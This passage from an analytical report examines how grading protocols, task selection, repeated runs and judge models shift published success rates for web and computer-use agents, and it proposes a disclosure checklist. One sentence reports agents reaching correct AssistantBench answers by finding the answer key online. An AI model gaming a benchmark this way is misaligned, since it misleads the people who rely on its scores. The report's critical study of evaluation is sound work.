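Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and making a weaker claim when J is low or differs between models. That check would have given a warning in biology but not in mathematics, where the data were compatible with equal J. The two models' mathematics scores differed by only 0.3 points, but the shared correction gave Qwen a clear lead of 8.9 points. Evaluators who want to compare agents should therefore audit each one separately, even when J appears equal across them.

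### Few tasks and repeated runs

Even with a perfect grader, the measured success rate would change if the evaluator chose other tasks or ran the agent again. With N tasks, one run of each and a true success rate of p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/N). If p is 70%, the standard error is 2.6 percentage points with 300 tasks and 7.7 with 35.

Bedi and colleagues used 100 of their 135 tasks to train a model, which left only 35 for testing. The trained model completed 40% of those 35 tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 25.7%. The 14.3-point gap is a difference of five tasks, and its 95% interval runs from −2.9 to 31.4 points, so the trained model may not be better.

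Comparing agents on the same tasks narrows the interval around their difference because some tasks are hard for every agent. On all 135 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 beat GPT-5.4 by 9.6 points (interval 2.2 to 17.8) when each used its developer's own computer-use tools. Treating the two results as unrelated samples would widen the interval to about −1 to 21, which includes zero, so the difference would no longer be clear.

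Repeated runs show how much an agent's success varies on the same task. In *The Benchmark Behind the Benchmark*, Zunic reports that Browser Use ran GPT-5.5 five times on 106 tasks with identical settings. The agent completed about 89 tasks in each run, but only 64 tasks in all five. It completed another 40 in some runs and never completed the remaining two.

Over these five runs, the agent completed 84% of tasks on average, 98% at least once, and 60% every time. Zunic recommends running agents more than once and showing the best of several attempts. The average is a better guide for most users, who run a task once and may not be able to tell which of five attempts was right. The 60% figure is more relevant for a job that has to work every day.

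If the 40 variable tasks all had the same chance of success, the success rate would vary by about three points from one run of the benchmark to the next. The standard error, which also accounts for the choice of tasks, is about 3.6 points for one run and 2.5 for the average of five. More repeats could not bring it below about two points, because the benchmark has only 106 tasks. Running 530 different tasks once each would give a more precise rate than running these 106 five times, with a standard error of 1.6 points, but it would not show how reliable the agent is on any of them.

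### Repeated judging, scores and medians

A language-model judge can also give different verdicts on the same finished run. Rosset and colleagues found that the Universal Verifier's kappa ranged from 0.64 to 0.71 across tests with identical prompts, largely because it wrote different criteria each time. A small improvement in a judge's measured accuracy may therefore be due to chance.

Zunic describes how Browser Use tried to reduce this noise. It applied the same judge four times to the same runs, changing only a setting that shouldn't have affected the result. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the success rate varied by 20 points. When the judge instead scored each run from 0 to 100 for how much of the task the agent had completed, the average score varied by half a point.

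A cut-off can turn a small change in scores into a large change in the success rate. Suppose 20 of 100 runs score 51 and the cut-off for success is 50. If a harmless change to the judge lowers those scores by two points, all 20 runs become failures. The success rate falls by 20 percentage points, but the average score falls by only 0.4 points.

Many real runs are this close. In one of Browser Use's tasks, the agent had to open a recommended page and report how many followers a top contributor had. The recommendations required a login, so the agent used another public page and correctly reported 227 followers. Zunic would give this run 60, a pass with a cut-off of 50, but accepts that someone could argue for 45, which would be a failure.

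The average score is steadier partly because it measures something other than the share of tasks completed. An agent with an average of 86 didn't necessarily finish 86% of its tasks. Partial scores on OSWorld 2.0 were likewise far higher than the share of tasks completed. Whether half a point is small also depends on how much agents' scores differ, and average scores may differ less than success rates do.

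Browser Use also has three judges score each run and takes the median, so that a single odd score doesn't distort the result. If the judges give 96, 98 and 10, the average is 68 but the median is 96. The company tried sending runs with large disagreements to a fourth model, but that model was inconsistent too, and the final score varied more than before. With the median, the score for the whole benchmark varies by about a point.

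### Why a consistent judge can still be wrong

In that example, the judge that gave a 10 may have been the only one to find a real mistake. Zunic describes a run in which the agent had to list items under $2,000 but set the filter to $20,000 at step 34 of 160. Every later step looked correct. A judge that overlooks step 34 will pass the run every time, so its perfect consistency doesn't show whether the agent succeeded.

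Taking the median score of three judges can make such errors more common. Suppose each judge independently has a 30% chance of detecting the wrong filter and gives a low score only if it does. The median is low only when at least two judges detect the mistake, which happens 22% of the time. If each judge had an 80% chance, the median would be low 90% of the time. Taking the median therefore helps only with mistakes that each judge usually detects.

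Zunic acknowledges that the company misses "a few real bugs" in return for a stable number, and that the result is "consistent, not correct". That tradeoff is reasonable for a team checking whether a change helped, provided the change doesn't affect how often the judge misses mistakes. But the number is a poor basis for telling customers how often the agent succeeds.

Evaluators' beliefs about a judge's errors can also change which agent they rank first. In one comparison, Claude Opus beat Grok on 44 tasks by an average of 12.3 points, while Grok beat Opus on 28 tasks by an average of 26.7. Opus won more tasks, but Grok had the higher average score. Browser Use chose Opus because it believed a 90-point gap on one task is "nearly always the judge being strange". People could check that claim by grading the runs with the largest gaps without seeing the scores or the agents' names.

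## How far the protocol moves published success rates

The cleanest way to measure the effect of grading is to grade the same finished runs in several ways, because the agent, tasks and websites stay the same. In published comparisons of this kind, changing the grader often moves the success rate by ten points or more, and in one case by 37 points. One agent's scores on different benchmarks can differ just as much, but the grader is then only one of several possible causes.

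### The same Online-Mind2Web runs under four graders

Xue and colleagues had people grade six agents on all 300 Online-Mind2Web tasks, then graded the same runs with three versions of WebJudge:

| Agent | People | WebJudge, GPT-4o | WebJudge, o4-mini | WebJudge-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 61.3% | 71.8% | 58.3% | 59.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 59.7% | 47.3% | 48.7% |
| SeeAct | 30.7% | 39.8% | 30.0% | 28.0% |
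| Browser Use | 30.0% | 40.1% | 26.0% | 24.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | 35.8% | 24.0% | 26.0% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% | 34.7% | 27.0% | 26.0% |

Operator ranks first and Claude 3.7 second under every grader, but the order of the other four agents changes. Agent-E is last under human grading but fourth under WebJudge with o4-mini, and Browser Use ranges from third to last. These changes mean little, because the four agents' human scores are only eight tasks apart.

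The choice of grader affects one of the paper's best-known findings, that most recent agents did no better than SeeAct, which dates from early 2024. Human graders scored Browser Use two tasks behind SeeAct, while WebJudge with GPT-4o scored it about one task ahead. It is safer to describe the four agents as tied.

WebJudge's randomness explains little of the difference between the columns. When Xue and colleagues ran the GPT-4o version three times, the standard deviation of the agents' success rates averaged 1.1 points and was at most 1.8. Operator's score under that version is 10.5 points higher than its score under human evaluation.

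### Scripts can change which agent wins

Xue and colleagues also added WebJudge's verdicts to the comparison of experts and scripts by Lù and colleagues. The table shows three of the four models tested as agents:

| Benchmark | Agent's model | Experts | Script | WebJudge, GPT-4o | WebJudge, o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% | 52.6% | 33.3% |
| WebArena | GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 46.2% | 32.1% |
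| WebArena | Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 44.9% | 29.5% |
| VisualWebArena | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.3% | 23.9% | 31.5% | 18.5% |
| VisualWebArena | GPT-4o | 35.9% | 17.4% | 31.5% | 20.7% |
| VisualWebArena | Qwen2.5-VL | 21.7% | 17.4% | 30.4% | 20.7% |

On WebArena, Claude's success rate was almost 22 percentage points higher than Qwen's when experts graded the runs, but only 1.3 points higher when scripts did. The percentages suggest that each agent made 78 runs, in which case 1.3 points is a single run. The success rate from the scripts was 89% of the experts' figure for Qwen but only 56% for Claude, so no single correction would fix both scores.

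On VisualWebArena, GPT-4o had the highest success rate when experts graded the runs, but Claude came first under the scripts. On WorkArena++, Claude and GPT-4o tied at 18.4% in the experts' grading, but Qwen scored higher than both under the scripts. Each agent made fewer than 100 runs per benchmark, so even the experts' ranking could change with another sample of tasks.

The best model for WebJudge also depends on which runs it grades. On Online-Mind2Web, WebJudge came closer to the human success rates with o4-mini than with GPT-4o. On the WebArena runs, it came closer with GPT-4o, with an average difference of 5.9 points compared with 10.5 for o4-mini.

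### Microsoft's re-scoring of three benchmarks

Rosset and colleagues used their stricter Universal Verifier to re-grade runs by two agents, Fara-7B and one built on GPT-5. The runs came from WebVoyager, Online-Mind2Web and WebTailBench. The 140 runs that their in-house experts had graded came from WebTailBench.

| Benchmark | Agent | Benchmark's own grader | Universal Verifier | Change in points |
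|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | Fara-7B | 74.6% | 37.9% | −36.7 |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5 | 90.6% | 71.0% | −19.6 |
| Online-Mind2Web | Fara-7B | 32.2% | 15.8% | −16.4 |
| Online-Mind2Web | GPT-5 | 62.0% | 48.6% | −13.4 |
| WebTailBench | Fara-7B | 39.6% | 23.2% | −16.4 |
| WebTailBench | GPT-5 | 62.5% | 39.9% | −22.6 |

GPT-5 stays ahead of Fara-7B on all three benchmarks, but the size of its lead depends on the grader. On WebVoyager the lead grows from 16 to 33 points, and on WebTailBench it shrinks from 23 to 17. A buyer deciding whether the larger model is worth its price could reach different conclusions from the same runs.

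The Universal Verifier also rejects many successful runs, so its lower figures are not the true success rates. On the in-house WebTailBench runs by Fara-7B, it had a false negative rate of 32% and a false positive rate of 1%. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction to the verifier's 23.2% success rate gives a true rate of about 33%, which is closer to the original grader's 39.6% than to the verifier's figure.

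The same correction fails for GPT-5 on WebVoyager. A verifier that missed 32% of successes and passed 1% of failures could report a success rate of at most 68%, but the verifier reported 71%. It must have missed a smaller share of GPT-5's successes, and nobody has measured how much smaller. For Fara-7B on WebVoyager, the two sets of measured error rates give corrected success rates of 49% and 55%. If either is roughly right, the original grader's 74.6% was far too high, though by less than the full 37 points.

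Changing the definition of success has a similar effect, even with the same verifier. On Online-Mind2Web, GPT-5's success rate under the Universal Verifier was 48.6% for outcome and 64.9% for process. The process rate is higher than the 62.0% from the benchmark's supposedly more lenient grader.

### Eleven judges and 104 runs

Browser Use tested more judges than either research team. Zunic reports that the company graded the same 104 finished runs with 11 judges, changing only the model. The strictest judge passed 62.5% of the runs and the most lenient passed 83.7%, a difference of 22 runs.

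The 11 judges unanimously passed 48 runs and unanimously failed nine. They disagreed on the other 47, or 45% of the total. The success rate would be 46% if a run needed a pass from every judge and 91% if it needed only one.

Some of the disagreement comes from tasks that leave success undefined. In the run where a login page forced the agent to use a different public page, five judges accepted the substitute and six did not, although all had the same screenshots and follower count. Resolving this would take a written rule about substitutes rather than a better model.

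Random variation may explain another part of the 21-point range. When Browser Use repeated its grading with one judge, the pass rate varied by 20 points. If these judges were as unstable, a 21-point range could arise even between models with the same standards. Grading the runs several times with each model would separate stable differences from noise.

The company sells a browser agent and used this result to argue for its own way of judging, which averages out such noise, so a wide range helps its case. The 104 runs had human labels, which should have shown which judge came closest to people. Zunic compares the judges only with one another, so the result shows how much judges can differ but doesn't help readers choose one.

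### Operator's three scores

OpenAI's Operator has three widely quoted success rates. They come from different tasks as well as different graders:

| Source | Tasks | Grader | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | WebVoyager, with an unspecified number removed | Not stated | 87% |
| Akkil and colleagues | 535 revised WebVoyager tasks | Two researchers per run | 68.6% |
| Xue and colleagues | 300 Online-Mind2Web tasks | At least two annotators per run | 61.3% |

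Part of Operator's drop from 87% to 68.6% must come from the harder tasks Akkil and colleagues used, although they present the drop as evidence for more rigorous evaluation. They replaced easy tasks that made up about 15% of the original set. If Operator would have passed all of those and failed every replacement, the swap would explain about 15 of the 18.4 points. If it instead passed the replacements at the same rate as the rest of the tasks, the swap would explain only about five.

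Grading could explain almost none of the drop or all of it. Suppose Operator truly succeeded on 68.6% of the tasks and OpenAI used WebVoyager's standard evaluator. With the error rates that Rosset and colleagues measured against their in-house experts, the reported success rate would be 66%. With the error rates they measured on Fara-7B's WebVoyager runs, using the Universal Verifier as the reference, it would be 87%, the same as OpenAI's figure. But people may have graded Operator's runs, so the match is not evidence that OpenAI used this evaluator.

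Removing tasks has a smaller effect unless a developer removes many. Operator succeeded on all the Apple tasks in the revised benchmark but on only 35% of those on Booking.com. Dropping every Booking.com task would raise Operator's overall rate from 68.6% to 71.0%.

The tests were also run on different dates. Between them, websites may have added CAPTCHAs or changed their layout, and OpenAI may have updated Operator. Akkil and colleagues let people solve CAPTCHAs on the sites a task required, which should have limited the effect of any new CAPTCHAs. An update to Operator would probably have raised its score, so it is unlikely to explain a drop.

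People graded both of the lower scores, so the 7.3-point difference between them is easier to interpret. Online-Mind2Web covers far more sites and has its own mix of easy and hard tasks. Operator completed 83.1% of the easy tasks, and its overall score implies it completed about 53% of the medium and hard ones. The same agent could therefore score anywhere between those figures on a benchmark with a different mix, even with the same graders.

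A different mix of tasks could also reverse the ranking. Claude 3.7 completed 90.4% of the easy tasks (those that take a person five steps or fewer), six more tasks than Operator, but only about 43% of the others. It would have come first on a benchmark made up only of easy tasks.

### What a simple search agent could solve

Xue and colleagues compared the difficulty of WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web using a deliberately simple agent. It wrote a Google query, opened one of the results and checked whether the answer was there. It couldn't do anything else on the website, such as set a filter, choose a date or fill in a form.

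The researchers graded the agent's runs by hand on 100 tasks from each benchmark. It solved 51% of the WebVoyager tasks and 22% of the Online-Mind2Web tasks. On Online-Mind2Web, it solved almost half of the easy tasks, 18% of the medium ones and 3% of the hard ones. Given the sample sizes, the true difference between the benchmarks is probably between about 16 and 42 points.

This is better evidence about the tasks than Operator's three scores, because the agent and the grading method stayed the same. But it doesn't mean that an agent's score on WebVoyager is 29 points too high, since a user who wants a fact is happy to get it from a search result, and a capable agent would solve most of those tasks anyway.

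By a rough calculation, the smaller share of search-friendly tasks in Online-Mind2Web could explain about eight of the 26 points that Operator drops between WebVoyager (87%) and Online-Mind2Web (61.3%). The calculation assumes that Operator passes every task the search agent can solve. On WebVoyager, those tasks account for 51 points of its score, so the other 36 points come from the remaining 49% of tasks, a success rate of 73%. If Operator did equally well on the Online-Mind2Web tasks that the search agent couldn't solve, it would score 79% on that benchmark. The rest of the drop would have to come from harder tasks of other kinds, OpenAI's unknown grader and task selection, or changes between the tests.

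### Leaderboards that mix graders

By 2026, several companies were reporting scores above 90% on Online-Mind2Web. Müller published a table with Browser Use at the top, on 97%. The table has a column showing whether each result's data is public but none for the grader, and the graders differ:

| Agent | Score | Who or what graded it |
|---|---|---|
| Browser Use Cloud | 97% | Browser Use's own judge |
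| GPT-5.4 | 93% | Not disclosed |
| Navigator n1 | 79% | People |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 69% | People |
| Operator | 61% | People |

Müller explains that his company used a new judge and that OpenAI published no judge for GPT-5.4. But a reader who looks only at the ranking would attribute the 36-point gap between Browser Use and Operator to the agents.

Most of that gap is probably real. A lenient judge can add only a few points to a score this high, because few failed runs remain for it to pass by mistake. Even if Browser Use's judge accepted 60% of failed runs and never rejected a successful one, the true rate behind a reported 97% would be 92.5%. That is far above 61% but below the 93% reported for GPT-5.4, so the order of the top two depends on their graders, which nobody has compared.

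Human grading has since produced similar scores for other agents. Yutori's announcement of its own web agent, *Introducing Navigator n1.5* (2026), first reported 94.5% from an internal evaluation. The benchmark's creators and Careerflow later scored the agent at 97.3%, so in this case the developer's figure was lower, by about eight tasks. Careerflow's *Submit Your Agent for Evaluation* lists another agent, Hark Handoff, at 97.67%, one task more than Navigator n1.5.

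Yutori also charts its rivals' scores and labels some of the differences in how they were measured. It marks GPT-5.4's 92.8% as self-reported with an undisclosed method, and Claude Opus 4.8's 84.1% as graded by a custom automatic judge at Browserbase. The chart still shows the scores side by side, but readers can tell from the labels which ones to compare.

The OSU NLP Group avoids the problem on the official leaderboard by listing human-graded and automatically graded results separately. It requires WebJudge with o4-mini for the automatic list. Without that rule, a developer could have added 13.5 points to Operator's score by switching the judge model to GPT-4o.

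Scores published with the first version of Navigator show how different the two lists can be. Yutori's *Introducing Navigator* (2025) gives both kinds for five agents:

| Agent | People | WebJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Navigator n1 | 78.7% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 69.0% | 57.3% |
| Operator | 61.3% | 58.3% |
| Claude 4.0 | 61.0% | 47.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 55.0% | 59.3% |

Gemini scores 7.7 points higher than Operator under human grading and one point lower under WebJudge. Claude 4.5 ranks last under human grading and second under WebJudge, but its two scores come from different runs. Yutori took the human-graded scores for both Claude models from Google's announcement of Gemini 2.5 and produced the WebJudge scores itself, using its own browser infrastructure. The change in Claude 4.5's rank may therefore be due more to the set-up than to the grader.

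If both of Navigator's scores come from the same runs, WebJudge must have rejected at least 18% of the runs that people accepted. With that error rate, an agent that truly succeeds on 97% of tasks could score no more than about 83%. As agents get closer to succeeding on every task, scores on the automatic list will increasingly reflect WebJudge's mistakes.

### Errors that spread when leaderboards copy scores

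Third-party leaderboards can lose these details. Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web* has useful notes on each score and advises readers to treat human grading as the clearest comparison. But its note on Claude 4.5 says that Yutori reported the human score "under identical evaluation settings", a description Yutori uses only for its WebJudge scores.

According to another note, OpenAI graded GPT-5.4 with a screenshot-based judge. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* says that the agent used "screenshot-based observations alone", which describes what the agent saw while working. The note may be based on a misreading of that phrase as a description of the grader.

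The denominator can also change. Steel.dev lists Agent Browser Protocol, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, at 90.53%, while Müller lists it at 86%. No whole number of successes out of 300 gives 90.53%, but 258 out of 285 does, and 258 out of 300 is exactly 86%. Both figures therefore probably use the same 258 successes, with 15 tasks excluded from Steel.dev's denominator but not from Müller's. The gap is larger for TinyFish's agent, which is listed at 90% on one site and 81% on the other.

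Careerflow's leaderboard lists an agent called ACT-2, based on GPT-5.4, with an average of 57.3%. ACT-2's scores on easy, medium and hard tasks are identical to those Steel.dev gives for ACT-1, an agent from August 2025. One of the sites has probably attached old results to the wrong agent.

WebVoyager results had similar problems before Online-Mind2Web existed. In Akkil and colleagues' comparison, the agent Wilbur's 53% success rate came from an automatic grader that saw one screenshot, Runner H's 67% from one that saw five, and Agent-E's 73.2% from a person. In He and colleagues' test, grading from a single screenshot lowered the success rate, so some of the 14-point gap between Wilbur and Runner H could come from the grader.

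### What the laboratories disclose

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.4 reports success rates of 75.0% on OSWorld-Verified, 67.3% on WebArena-Verified and 92.8% on Online-Mind2Web. Scripts grade the first two benchmarks, so a reader can tell from the benchmark's name how the runs were graded. Online-Mind2Web runs can be graded by people or by a model judge, and outsiders cannot tell which was used for the 92.8%, the highest of the three scores.

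R&D World (2026) collected OSWorld-Verified scores from Anthropic's and OpenAI's own documents: 85.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 85.0% for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, 83.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 78.7% for GPT-5.5. The highest and lowest Claude scores differ by about seven tasks. Epoch AI found faulty tasks in the benchmark, so these scores cannot show which Claude model is best. GPT-5.5 is further behind, but each company ran its own agent, which may explain some of the gap.

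Laboratories have begun to describe their OSWorld 2.0 protocols more fully. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for GPT-6.2's predecessor, labels its result a partial score on the offline tasks and gives the date of the benchmark version. OpenAI's earlier announcement of GPT-5.6 Sol did not name the measure.

The comparison with Anthropic is still difficult. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 70.2% for Claude Opus 5, but leaves Claude Fable 5.1 blank. OpenAI took its Claude score from the official leaderboard, where the benchmark's creators had run the model themselves, rather than rely on the modified tasks and grading in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1.

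Opus 5 now has at least four partial scores on OSWorld 2.0 and its later versions:

| Set-up | Partial score for Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|
| Public leaderboard, original release | 68.3% |
| Offline tasks with official settings, as OpenAI reports it | 70.2% |
| Anthropic's launch figures for Fable 5.1 | 75.4% |
| Public leaderboard, newer release | 77.7% |

The 75.4% comes from Tabbit's summary of Anthropic's announcement and presumably reflects the modified tasks and grading. GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% is higher than two of these scores and lower than the other two, so both companies could truthfully publish a chart with their own model ahead.

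Anthropic's figures also depend heavily on the measure. Fable 5.1 has a partial score of 77.9%, but AnotherWrapper's *OSWorld 2.0 (Strict)*, a page that collects model results, lists 41.7% when a task counts only if the agent passes every checkpoint. OpenAI's table has no strict score for GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI adds that each score is the best result across effort settings, which control how long the model thinks. This is reasonable if one setting is better and customers can choose it. But if five settings were equally good and each score had a random error of about three points, the best of them would be about 3.5 points too high on average. Google's 69.2% for Gemini 4 Argon on the same offline tasks is the best of three runs, which would add about 2.5 points with the same random error. The gap between the two models is 3.4 points, so it could come largely from how each company chose which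 result to publish.

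## What to report with a success rate

A reader can check a success rate only if the developer also publishes its evaluation method. The European Union's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to follow "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) points out that the Act gives little guidance on what such an evaluation should contain. In practice, developers decide for themselves what to include or follow the rules of a particular benchmark.

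### The reporting list

| What to report | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Task list and version | Benchmarks replace tasks, so one name can cover different tests |
| Tasks removed or reworded | Dropping tasks that the agent would have failed raises the rate |
| Model, surrounding software and step limit | The same model can score ten points apart in two set-ups |
| Dates and location | Websites change over time and differ between countries |
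| Attempts, retries and human help | Each can turn a failure into a success |
| Definition of success | Partial credit can more than double the figure |
| Grader, with its exact version and prompt | Two judges can differ by 20 points on the same runs |
| Who reviewed which runs | Correcting only failures can only raise the rate |
| Verdicts changed in each direction | A small net change can hide many mistakes |
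| Audit results for passes and for failures | Readers can estimate the true rate from them |
| Margin of error | A small lead may be due to chance |
| The runs themselves | Outsiders can grade them again |

A benchmark's name isn't enough to report, because its tasks can change. *Online-Mind2Web Benchmark*, the project's code page (Xue, Qi and colleagues), says that outdated tasks will be replaced regularly, where possible with tasks of similar length on the same websites. On Careerflow's copy of the leaderboard, Gemini 2.5's scores fit a benchmark with 83 easy, 143 medium and 74 hard tasks, while those of Navigator n1.5 and Hark Handoff fit 83, 141 and 76. At least two tasks were therefore replaced or moved to another level, and these counts wouldn't reveal replacements within a level.

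In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) describe HAL, a Princeton project that tests many agents with the same software. They found that some providers replace the model behind a name without telling anyone. This can happen to a judge as easily as to an agent, so the date of grading also belongs in the report.

The judge's prompt matters because one instruction can change a comparison between agents. In *Same Executions, Different Gaps*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) had a judge grade runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-VL on 300 tasks. Claude led by 8.3 points when the judge was asked whether each run had probably succeeded, but by only 1.3 points when it was asked whether the record supported success. With other combinations of judge and screenshots, the lead shrank less, by 1.2 to 3.7 points.

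Wang and colleagues then let the first judge mark runs as unresolved, which it did for 23.2% of Claude's runs and 12.7% of Qwen's. Even if every other verdict is right, Claude's success rate could be anywhere from 14.3% to 37.5% and Qwen's from 13.0% to 25.7%, depending on how the unresolved runs ended. Readers can work out these ranges only if the developer reports unresolved runs separately.

Released runs also need to include the evidence required to grade them. In one of these tasks, the agent had to select the product in the second row and second column of a page. Qwen chose from the wrong row, but the judge gave both agents the same verdict because the record didn't show where each product had been. The judge gave them different verdicts once the researchers added the saved page layout.

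### What the existing rules leave out

The main sets of reporting rules each cover a different part of the list, but none includes how often the grader wrongly passed and wrongly failed runs by the developer's own agent.

Akkil and colleagues want developers to publish completion times and either videos or full sets of screenshots. Time matters to someone waiting for an answer, and Operator took anywhere from 29 seconds to about 23 minutes per task. The times and recordings, together with their rules on retries and human help, give readers a good account of how the runs took place. To address grading errors, they recommend that people grade everything, but their reporting guidelines don't include a margin of error. The margin for Operator's 68.6% success rate on 535 tasks would be about four percentage points either way.

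OSU NLP Group set rules for Online-Mind2Web to make scores comparable. Agents must start on the website named in the task instead of on Google. The action history must contain only what the agent did, such as clicks and typed text, because the judge passes too many runs when the agent's answers include invented claims. For automatic grading, WebJudge must use o4-mini. The 2025 rules also required developers to submit every run, and the group promised to verify the automatic results and spot-check any human grades submitted with them. A leaderboard entry now needs both a WebJudge result and human grading by Careerflow.

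These rules barely cover how the runs took place. The 2025 file format recorded the task, its identifier and the agent's actions, but had no field for the date, location, retries or human help. Kohli says Careerflow has since helped improve the format. The human-graded list also combines the work of different graders. The company Halluminate supplied the human grades that Yutori published for its first Navigator agent, while Careerflow graded that agent's successor.

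In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) present the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for benchmark builders. It comes closest to requiring an audit, because they ask for evidence of a judge's accuracy, consistency and agreement with people. They also ask for comparisons with simple baselines. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, because the tasks it passed were impossible and the correct response was to change nothing. A score of 45% on the airline tasks is therefore only seven points higher than the score of an agent that does nothing.

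None of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed met every reporting item. Some benchmark makers have begun to assess their own work. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), for example, applies the checklist to its own benchmark and names the lack of a human baseline as the main gap. But even if a benchmark met every item on the checklist, a developer could still drop 50 of its tasks or send only the failures to reviewers.

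HAL publishes more about each result than most leaderboards. Its Online-Mind2Web page gives the cost and number of runs, offers the records for download and marks the results that its team has reproduced. It also shows that the surrounding software matters: GPT-5 completed 42.3% of the tasks with SeeAct and 32.0% with Browser Use. However, reproducing a result with the same grader repeats the grader's mistakes, and the page has no column for those. The page's intervals show only the range across repeated runs, and all 22 results come from single runs, so none has an interval.

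Some proposals from 2026 fill particular gaps. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) asks for the exact model, the surrounding software, the environment, separate outcome measures, repeated trials with the frequency of human help, and archived records. It distinguishes tasks the agent technically completed from those an outside party verified, but doesn't mention removed tasks. Dong and colleagues add timestamps, the evaluation date and a cause for each failure. They ask for the grader's false negative rate but not its false positive rate, although false positives are the errors that inflate an agent's success rate.

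*Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) proposes reporting what information a success depended on. An agent can give the right answer because it found the benchmark's answer key, and Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases on AssistantBench in which agents came across the answers online. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar, 2026) suggests a common format for passing agents' outputs and tool calls to graders. That could make runs from different companies easier to re-grade, but the format is an early draft that nobody has validated.

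### A model disclosure

For the 600-run example, everything on the list fits into a paragraph and a small table. The task and website details are invented.

> The agent attempted all 600 tasks in version 3 of the benchmark once each, from a US address, between 2 and 6 November 2026. The developer moved 40 expired dates forward and made no other changes. People solved CAPTCHAs in 12 runs and gave no other help. Nobody repeated a run, and blocked runs count as failures. A run succeeds only if the agent completes the whole task. A language-model judge graded every run. Two people then independently re-graded 60 random passes and 60 random failures without seeing the judge's verdicts, and a third settled disagreements. The developer has published the agent's settings, the judge's exact version and prompt, and all the runs.

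| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Success rate according to the judge | 68.5% (411 of 600) |
| Passes that reviewers changed to failures | 8 of 60 |
| Failures that reviewers changed to successes | 20 of 60 |
| Estimated success rate after the audit | 69.9% |
| 95% interval | 63% to 77% |

A reader can redo the calculation from these rows. The headline figure should be the audited estimate, "about 70%", with the judge's rate beside it for comparison with other agents graded by the same judge. The interval covers only uncertainty from the audit. Adding uncertainty from the choice of tasks would widen it by less than half a percentage point on each side.

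A claim that one agent beats another needs evidence about the difference between their success rates. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, the success rates the judge gave two agents were both about six points too low, so the gap between them was almost right. Correcting each rate separately brought both closer to the truth but made the gap 6.9 points too large.

One recommendation is to have people grade both agents' runs on the same random sample of tasks, then combine those grades with the judge's verdicts on all the tasks. With 50 tasks, this reduced the mean squared error by 17% to 37% compared with using the human grades alone. But the 95% interval identified the better agent in only 48% to 62% of samples, even though its lead was 10.7 points according to human grading. A developer claiming a smaller improvement would need many more graded runs.

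### Questions to ask about a published figure

The questions below are in order of how far the answer moved, or could have moved, a success rate in one case.

| Question | Example | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Does the figure count finished tasks or partial credit? | Sai on OSWorld 2.0 | 45 points |
| Who or what graded the runs? | Fara-7B on WebVoyager | 37 points |
| How hard were the tasks? | Operator on easy tasks and on the rest | 30 points |
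| How many attempts did the agent get? | Browser Use, at least one success in five against the average | 14 points |
| What software surrounded the model? | GPT-5 with SeeAct and with Browser Use | 10 points |
| Did people review passes as well as failures? | The 600-run example | 9 points |
| Did the developer remove tasks? | Browser Use on WebVoyager | Up to 8 points |
| What happened to blocked runs? | An agent blocked on 10 of 100 tasks | 8 points |
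| What is the margin of error? | A 70% success rate on 300 tasks | 5 points either way |

When a success rate is very high, a lenient judge has few failed runs to pass by mistake, so removed tasks and extra attempts can matter more than the grader.

Browser Use published many of these details with its 97% success rate on Online-Mind2Web. Müller says the company kept all 300 tasks and counted runs on unavailable sites as failures. The company also released its prompts, results and judgments, along with code for repeating the test. The announcement doesn't say where the test was run, how many attempts the agent had per task or how often the company's own judge agreed with people. With nine failures in 300 tasks, the interval is about 94% to 98%, accounting only for chance.

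An outsider could fill the largest gap by re-grading 60 random passes. If all 60 proved correct, wrong passes would probably make up less than 6% of the total, which would put the true rate above 91%. The outsider would need to see the pages and data behind each answer, but screenshots aren't on Müller's list of released material.

OpenAI reported far fewer of these details for GPT-5.4's 92.8% on the same benchmark. According to Müller, it published neither the judge nor the surrounding software nor the result for each task. The score also can't be a simple count of successes out of 300 tasks, since 278 would give 92.7% and 279 would give 93.0%. OpenAI may have averaged several runs, which would be harmless, or it may have removed tasks or given partial credit, which would not, but readers can't tell which it did. Steel.dev advises comparing judges' scores only when the judge, the runs or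 screenshots, and the task-level results are public, which rules out this score.

Useful disclosure can be brief. After outside graders raised Navigator n1.5's score, Yutori (2026) left the original, lower score on the page. Yutori's *Navigator n2* (2026) labels its 65.2% on OSWorld 2.0 a partial score and gives the cost per task, $1.46. TinyFish describes a task its agent completed on a later attempt through a different proxy, but says the run it submitted to the benchmark failed.

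### What disclosure costs

Most items on the list take almost no effort to report, because the developer already knows which tasks it removed and when it ran them. Releasing the runs is harder, because screenshots can show names, addresses and payment details, and blurring these details may hide the evidence that a task succeeded. Test accounts with invented details avoid most of this problem. If real accounts are unavoidable, an outside grader can examine the runs in confidence and publish a verdict and a reason for each task, though readers then have to trust the grader.

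OSU NLP Group publishes its verdicts on individual tasks partly to help developers who can't run every task for reasons of cost, privacy or law. A developer that tests only 200 of the 300 tasks can compare its score with other agents' results on the same 200 instead of their results on all 300.

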